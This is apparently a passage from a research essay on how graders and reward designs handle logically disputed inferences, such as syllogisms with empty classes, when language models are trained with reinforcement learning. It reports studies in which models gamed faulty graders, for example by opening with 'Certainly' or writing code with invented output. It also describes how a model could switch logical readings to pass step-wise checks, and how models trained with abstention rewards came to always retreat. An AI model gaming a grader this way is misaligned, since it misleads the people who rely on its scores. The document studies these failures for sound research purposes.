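These numbers are undefined until someone chooses *r\**. Suppose a grader built on Prover9 marks the 24 traditional forms of syllogism, and a model answers "valid" and "invalid" equally often on each. If the designer intended the modern reading, the grader makes no mistakes and *J* is 1. If the designer intended the traditional reading, it rejects the correct answer and accepts the incorrect one on all nine disputed forms. Both error rates are then 9/24, or 37.5%, and *J* is 0.25 overall and −1 on the disputed forms alone.

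The overall figure can also hide the problem. On a test that covers all 256 forms equally, the mismatched grader has a *J* of 0.93, so it looks like a good grader with a few wrong labels.

### Random and systematic errors

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment they cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were reversed. It learned nothing when they reversed half. Other models tolerate fewer reversals, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

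A systematic error depends on some property of the question or response, so a model can learn to trigger it or avoid it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on decimal arithmetic with deliberately faulty graders. When one grader rejected correct answers in a particular format, the model stopped using that format and then learned almost as well as with a perfect grader.

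Faults that reward wrong answers did more damage. When the grader accepted any response containing "Certainly", one model began its responses with that word, and its accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model wrote code with invented output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when trained without the fault. The grader's error rate at the start of training didn't predict these results.

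A consistently modern or traditional key contains a systematic error by the other standard, since it is wrong about the same nine forms every time. But it doesn't offer the model a shortcut like "python". The model gets full marks by correctly applying a logic that many experts accept, so its training reward climbs normally and training doesn't collapse. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a trusted reward alongside the one used in training. For disputed inferences, a designer would need to report two trusted rewards, one for each standard.

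### A mixed key teaches the majority convention

Developers often combine training questions from several sources, which may follow different conventions. Suppose the disputed questions look alike to the model wherever they come from, and a fraction *q* of them have the label "valid". If the model says "valid" with probability *p*, its expected reward is:

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = (1 − *q*) + *p*(2*q* − 1)

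This is a straight line in *p*, with slope 2*q* − 1. When *q* is more than one half, saying "valid" more often always increases the reward. With 60% of the labels "valid", the results are:

| How often the model says "valid" | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.60 |
| 60% of the time, matching the labels | 0.52 |
| Half the time | 0.50 |
| Never | 0.40 |

Training therefore pushes the model, on every disputed question, towards whichever convention has more questions in the training set. It doesn't reward the model for reflecting the split in the labels, even though the split is the most accurate information the key contains. Changing *q* from 51% to 49% would reverse the best answer on all of these questions.

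Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a matching result for Group Relative Policy Optimization, the algorithm in the first section's example. They model training as a competition between good and bad answers, and show that the sign of *J* determines which takes over and its size affects only how fast. For a disputed key, "valid" takes the place of "good" and "invalid" the place of "bad". The grader accepts "valid" with probability *q* and "invalid" with probability 1 − *q*, so *J* = *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1, the same as the slope.

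At *q* = 0.6, *J* is 0.2. When the model is evenly divided between the two answers, their average advantages differ by 0.4, compared with 2 if all the labels agreed. Learning is slower but reaches the same end point. Rad and colleagues found the predicted change of direction at *J* = 0 when they trained a small model to write Python programs. The experiment that reversed 40% of rewards corresponds to *q* = 0.6, and its result is also consistent with the prediction. However, a mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, while these questions have only two possible answers.

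The result assumes that the model can't tell the sources apart. If one source uses formal symbols and another uses textbook English, the model can learn a convention for each. It may also memorise individual labels if training repeats the same questions hundreds of times.

Many developers also add a penalty, called a KL penalty, for moving away from the starting model, which can leave the trained model giving a mixture of answers. With a penalty of weight β on the plain expected reward, the optimal odds of saying "valid" are the starting odds multiplied by *e* to the power (2*q* − 1)/β. If *q* = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a model that starts evenly divided would end up saying "valid" 88% of the time. It would match the 60% share in the labels only if β were about 0.49.

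Supervised fine-tuning, the method Jiang and colleagues used with IIBench, treats the same labels differently. It maximises the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each label:

*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

This is highest when *p* = *q*. In the ideal case, fine-tuning on a 60–40 key gives a model that outputs "valid" 60% of the time, while reinforcement learning on the same key gives one that always outputs "valid". Neither model learns that the answer depends on whether unicorns exist.

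### Seven ways to grade a disputed question

Designers can avoid this outcome by changing the questions, the key or the reward. The table compares the main options for the unicorn argument:

| Design | Response that earns full marks | What the designer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| State the convention | The verdict that follows from it | A precise rule in each question |
| Choose a logic by domain | The verdict in that domain's logic | A way to classify every question |
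| Remove disputed questions | None, because the question is gone | A program that finds the disputes |
| Accept either key | "Valid" or "invalid" | A check that each solution keeps to one standard |
| Reward conditional answers | "Valid if there are any unicorns" | A way to check the condition |
| Match the spread of human answers | A stated share close to the human one | Many people's verdicts on each question |
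| Allow abstention | A verdict that matches the key, with part marks for "I don't know" | A value for abstaining |

### Stating a convention, choosing one or avoiding the question

A prompt can state the convention in one sentence. One prompt in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* tells the model to "Assume every term denotes a non-empty set." Its sample question has the premises "All Q are P" and "All R are Q" and the conclusion "Some P are R". This is the disputed form Bamalip, so the label depends on that assumption. A shorter template printed with the same question omits the sentence. The paper studies how learned prefixes disturb a model's answers, so it doesn't test the effect of the omission. Andrieu and Sileo's results are better evidence that a model can use such a sentence.

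Stating the convention in a question helps in training only if the model has to use that statement to answer correctly. If every question states the traditional convention, a model can earn full marks by always using that convention, and may go on using it when a user intends the other. A designer can prevent this by including each disputed argument twice, once under each convention, so that a model has to follow the stated convention to get more than half of these questions right. This doesn't settle what the model should do when a user states no convention.

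A designer can assign different logics to different domains. The grader might use the modern reading for mathematics, Belnap's four values for unchecked reports, and default reasoning for everyday generalisations. This resembles the pluralist view that each logic suits a particular kind of language, and it lets a model learn different habits for different settings.

However, many questions don't clearly belong to one domain. "All employees hired this week have badges, so some employees hired this week have badges" could come from a security policy, where the class may be empty, or from a manager's report, where the listener would assume that it isn't. If graders classify such questions inconsistently, the answer key will again be mixed for those questions. This design seems untested as a way to train models on disputed inferences.

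Removing disputed questions is easy for syllogisms. A program can test each argument with and without the assumption that every class has members, and drop the argument if the verdicts differ. The remaining labels are correct on both readings. This would remove few questions from a set that covers all 256 forms, but 37.5% of the Syllogistic Probe and about 16% of IIBench's core.

The larger problem is that the model gets no guidance on the missing cases, which users will still bring. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a small model to recognise questions that lack necessary information. In a comparison run that left those questions out of training, accuracy on answerable questions rose from 57.2% to 67.5%, but the share of unanswerable questions the model declined to answer fell from 68.1% to 4.4%.

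### Accepting either key

A grader could instead mark both "valid" and "invalid" correct on a disputed question. This is fair to both sides, but on a test, any guess gets full marks. In training, all the answers in a group get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question. For questions with a one-word answer, accepting either key therefore has the same effect as removing the question, except that the developer still pays to generate the answers.

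It is riskier when the grader marks a solution one step at a time. Consider this argument, with the reading that makes each step valid:

1. There are no unicorns. (premise)
2. So all unicorns are hairy. (modern)
3. So some unicorns are hairy. (traditional)
4. So there is a unicorn. (both)

Each step of the argument is valid on at least one reading, but the whole argument is valid on neither, and its conclusion contradicts its premise. A grader that accepted steps valid on either reading would give the argument full marks, and a model trained with this grader could learn to switch readings whenever that made a proof easier.

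A consistency check prevents this. The grader starts with a list of permitted standards, removes each one that rejects a step, and fails the solution if none remain. Here it removes the traditional reading at line 2 and the modern reading at line 3, so the solution fails at line 3. A solution passes if at least one permitted reading accepts every step.

The check needs more computation as the number of disputes grows. Existential import, explosion and excluded middle allow two choices each, so there are eight combinations to track. The check also covers only one solution at a time, so a model could still switch readings between answers. To detect that, the grader can put several questions in one prompt and keep the same list for all of them.

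A related option is to penalise only the steps that every permitted standard rejects, without rewarding the rest. Xu and colleagues developed a method for training models with graders whose rejections are reliable but whose acceptances aren't, such as a short set of tests for a program. The method makes rejected answers less likely and treats accepted ones as unlabelled. It also reduces the update when few answers in a group pass, because making failed answers less likely helps little if the model has no better ones to give instead.

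After this training, Qwen3-4B solved an average of 52.86% of problems at least once in 16 attempts across five tests of programming, logic and mathematics. The average was 48.93% after standard training and 46.85% before either. Xu and colleagues didn't study disputed logics, where a pass would mean "valid by some standard" instead of "no error found yet". The method suits that case because it doesn't require deciding which standard is right, but it also doesn't directly encourage the model to explain the dispute.

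### Rewarding conditional answers

The conditional answer "valid if there are any unicorns" is correct on both readings. Suppose the grader gives it credit *c* on every disputed question, whatever the label. On the mixed key, "valid" scores *q* on average and "invalid" scores 1 − *q*, so the conditional answer is best when *c* is greater than both. Half marks aren't enough at *q* = 0.6, and at *q* = 0.9, *c* must exceed 0.9. Full marks make the conditional answer best for any mixed key.

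The grader also has to reject unnecessary conditions. Otherwise a model could write "valid if every class has a member" for all 24 traditional forms and be marked right on all of them without knowing which nine are disputed. For syllogisms, a program can check this exactly. It first looks for a counterexample to the argument as written. If it finds one, it adds the model's condition and looks again. A condition earns full marks only if the argument is invalid without it and valid with it. For the rose argument in the SemEval section, "if there are any trees" would pass this check and "if there are any roses" would not.

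Other conditions are harder to check by program. A model might say that a conclusion follows "if the stock record is reliable", and a grader would need a judge to decide whether this identifies the dispute. Liang and colleagues used such a judge for missing information. In one of their examples, the question gives an equation for *x* and asks for *x*² + *y*, without defining *y*. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

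| Question | Response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with the missing information correctly identified | 1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", without a correct explanation | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Any other answer | 0 |

After training with supervised examples and reinforcement learning, the 3B model declined to answer 68.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%. It declined and correctly identified the problem in 55.1%, up from 0.6%. Its accuracy on answerable questions also rose, from 48.8% to 57.2%, although it wrongly declined slightly more of them.

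Without the penalty for declining answerable questions, the model declined 82.4% of unanswerable questions but also 36.2% of answerable ones. When Liang and colleagues removed the reward for explanations, the share of correct explanations fell only from 55.1% to 50.2%, but when they removed the supervised examples, it fell to 8.5%. A designer who wants conditional answers should probably show the model some before rewarding them.

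These results are the closest evidence for the conditional design, but they don't test it directly. Liang and colleagues excluded questions whose meaning is unclear, and their unanswerable questions mostly lack a fact or contain a false premise. "I don't know" is a suitable reply when *y* is undefined, but a poor one to the unicorn argument, because someone who understands the dispute knows what the answer depends on.

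### Rewarding a stated probability

A grader can also ask for a verdict and a level of confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty known as the Brier score to the usual reward. If *z* is 1 for an answer that matches the key and 0 otherwise, and *k* is the model's stated confidence, the reward is:

*z* − (*k* − *z*)²

They prove that the best response is the answer most likely to match the key, with its true probability of doing so. For a key with 60% "valid" labels, the expected rewards are:

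| Response | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| "Valid", 100% confident | 0.20 |
| "Valid", 60% confident | 0.36 |
| "Valid", 50% confident | 0.35 |
| "Invalid", 40% confident | 0.16 |

The model still chooses the majority verdict, but training now rewards it for reporting the split. Some scoring rules that reward honest confidence can also discourage correct answers. If Damani and colleagues had used a logarithmic penalty, "valid" at 60% confidence would earn about −0.07 on average. A certainly wrong answer, such as "banana", would earn 0 at 0% confidence, so training would favour it over "valid".

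In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, the new reward reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03 on questions that require combining several passages. Accuracy was 62.1%, almost the same as the 63.0% from ordinary training. On six other datasets, the gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46 from ordinary training.

For disputed inferences, the confidence figure is still easy to misread. "Valid, 60% confident" here means a 60% chance that the label came from a traditional source, though it sounds like uncertainty about a fact. More study of unicorns or logic wouldn't raise the figure. It would fall if a developer added more questions from modern sources, even though the argument stayed the same.

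The number is more useful when it has an explicit meaning, such as the share of people who would accept an inference. In Newstead and Griggs's experiment, 73% accepted the step from "all M are K" to "some M are K". A grader could ask the model to estimate that share and subtract the squared error of the estimate from the reward. It shouldn't compare each verdict with a randomly chosen participant's, because that would be another mixed key, with *q* = 0.73, and the model would learn to say "valid" every time.

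Matching the spread of human judgments requires many judgments per question. If 73% of people would give a particular answer, an estimate from five people has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, and an estimate from 100 people still has one of about 4. Matching the spread also only shows how people would respond to the inference, so a user who wants to know whether a proof is sound needs a different answer.

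### Allowing abstention

Abstention is the design with the most evidence, because researchers study it to reduce confident mistakes of all kinds. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test from Meta, combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitely. Some lack information, some have false premises, and some have no commonly agreed answer. The test counts a caveat as an abstention, so "valid if there are any unicorns" would probably pass. But "it depends" might pass too, since the grader checks only whether the model abstained, not whether its reason was right.

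Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and 2025. Two models with extra training for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. They often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer. In tests of successive versions of a model called Tülu 3, abstention fell after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models.

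Later studies suggest that the problem has continued. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that leading models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of under-specified questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning made its test model better at detecting missing information and abstaining, but the model still sometimes answered after detecting that information was missing. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes rewarding efficient reasoning as a remedy, which fits Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning often made abstention worse.

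Models may be especially unlikely to abstain on disputed inferences, because nothing in the question looks wrong. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested how six image-interpreting models handle instructions for robots. The models abstained in 41.3% of cases where the instruction mentioned an object that wasn't there, but in only 2.6% of cases where it could refer to more than one object. An argument with two defensible verdicts is more like an ambiguous instruction than one that mentions a missing object.

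The simplest way to encourage abstention is to give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a value *c* between them for "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate values of *c* can reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But on a mixed key, abstaining is like giving a conditional answer, and it scores higher on average than giving the majority answer only if *c* is greater than the majority label's share.

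Raising *c* also risks training a model to always take the safer option. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network trained to solve a maze or retreat to a safe square that was much easier to reach. With *c* = 0.4, standard methods soon produced a network that always retreated, while with *c* = 0.1 the network almost never retreated. Once a network nearly always chooses the same outcome, it rarely samples the alternatives, so it gets almost no training signal that could change its behaviour.

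Arora and colleagues replaced the average reward with a sum of logarithms:

(1 − *c*) log *P*(success) + *c* log(1 − *P*(error))

The first term falls steeply when success becomes rare, so training keeps pushing the model to solve problems. On AIME, a set of competition math problems, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% but lowered the success rate by only 3.1 points. Almost all the new abstentions therefore replaced wrong answers.

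That is a good result for mathematics, where a stronger model can solve more of the problems it now declines, but greater ability doesn't help with a mixed key. A perfect logician who didn't know the source of each label would still disagree with 40% of the labels and would always have to abstain on the same questions.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, criticises tests that give no credit for "I don't know". It proposes that each test state how confident a model should be before answering. A designer can enforce a confidence target *t* by giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 75%, the deduction is 3, so answering "valid" on the 60–40 key scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, and abstaining is better. The proposal makes the penalty for a mistake explicit,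 but the test would also have to state its logical convention to make the standard of correctness explicit.

### A precedent from decision theory

Decision theorists have a similar dispute about *Newcomb's problem*. You can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence about what is in the closed box, so if the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only that box has an expected value of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is in the closed box and the open one always adds $1,000.

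Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent that tries to maximise its score from an overseer. The overseer uses one decision theory to value actions, and the agent may use another to choose the action with the best score. Suppose that, in Newcomb's problem, the overseer sees only which boxes the agent takes and scores the choice by its expected value. An evidential overseer gives the higher score for taking one box, and a causal overseer for taking both. The agent then chooses as the overseer's theory recommends, whichever theory it uses itself. If the overseer instead opens the closed box and bases the score on the money inside, the agent has to predict the result, so its own theory affects its choice.

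A grader that marks the unicorn argument, like the overseer who sees only the choice, applies its standard directly to the answer, and no later event shows whether "valid" was right. A bad inference in an arithmetic program or a bridge design may eventually cause a visible failure, but a model trained on a disputed syllogism has only the grader's standard to learn from.

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of capability and attitude questions about Newcomb-like problems. The capability questions, such as what causal decision theory recommends in a given case, have answers that all sides accept. The attitude questions ask which choice or theory the model favours, and decision theorists disagree about which is right. Researchers can score the capability answers as right or wrong and use the attitude answers to describe the model's leanings.

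The same division would work for logic. "Is this argument valid on the modern reading?" and "Is it valid on the traditional reading?" both have answers that a program can check, and a model that understands the dispute should get both right. The model's answer to "Is this argument valid?" shows which convention it uses by default. Evaluators can report that default separately, and a developer who wants to change it can openly choose a convention and train for it.
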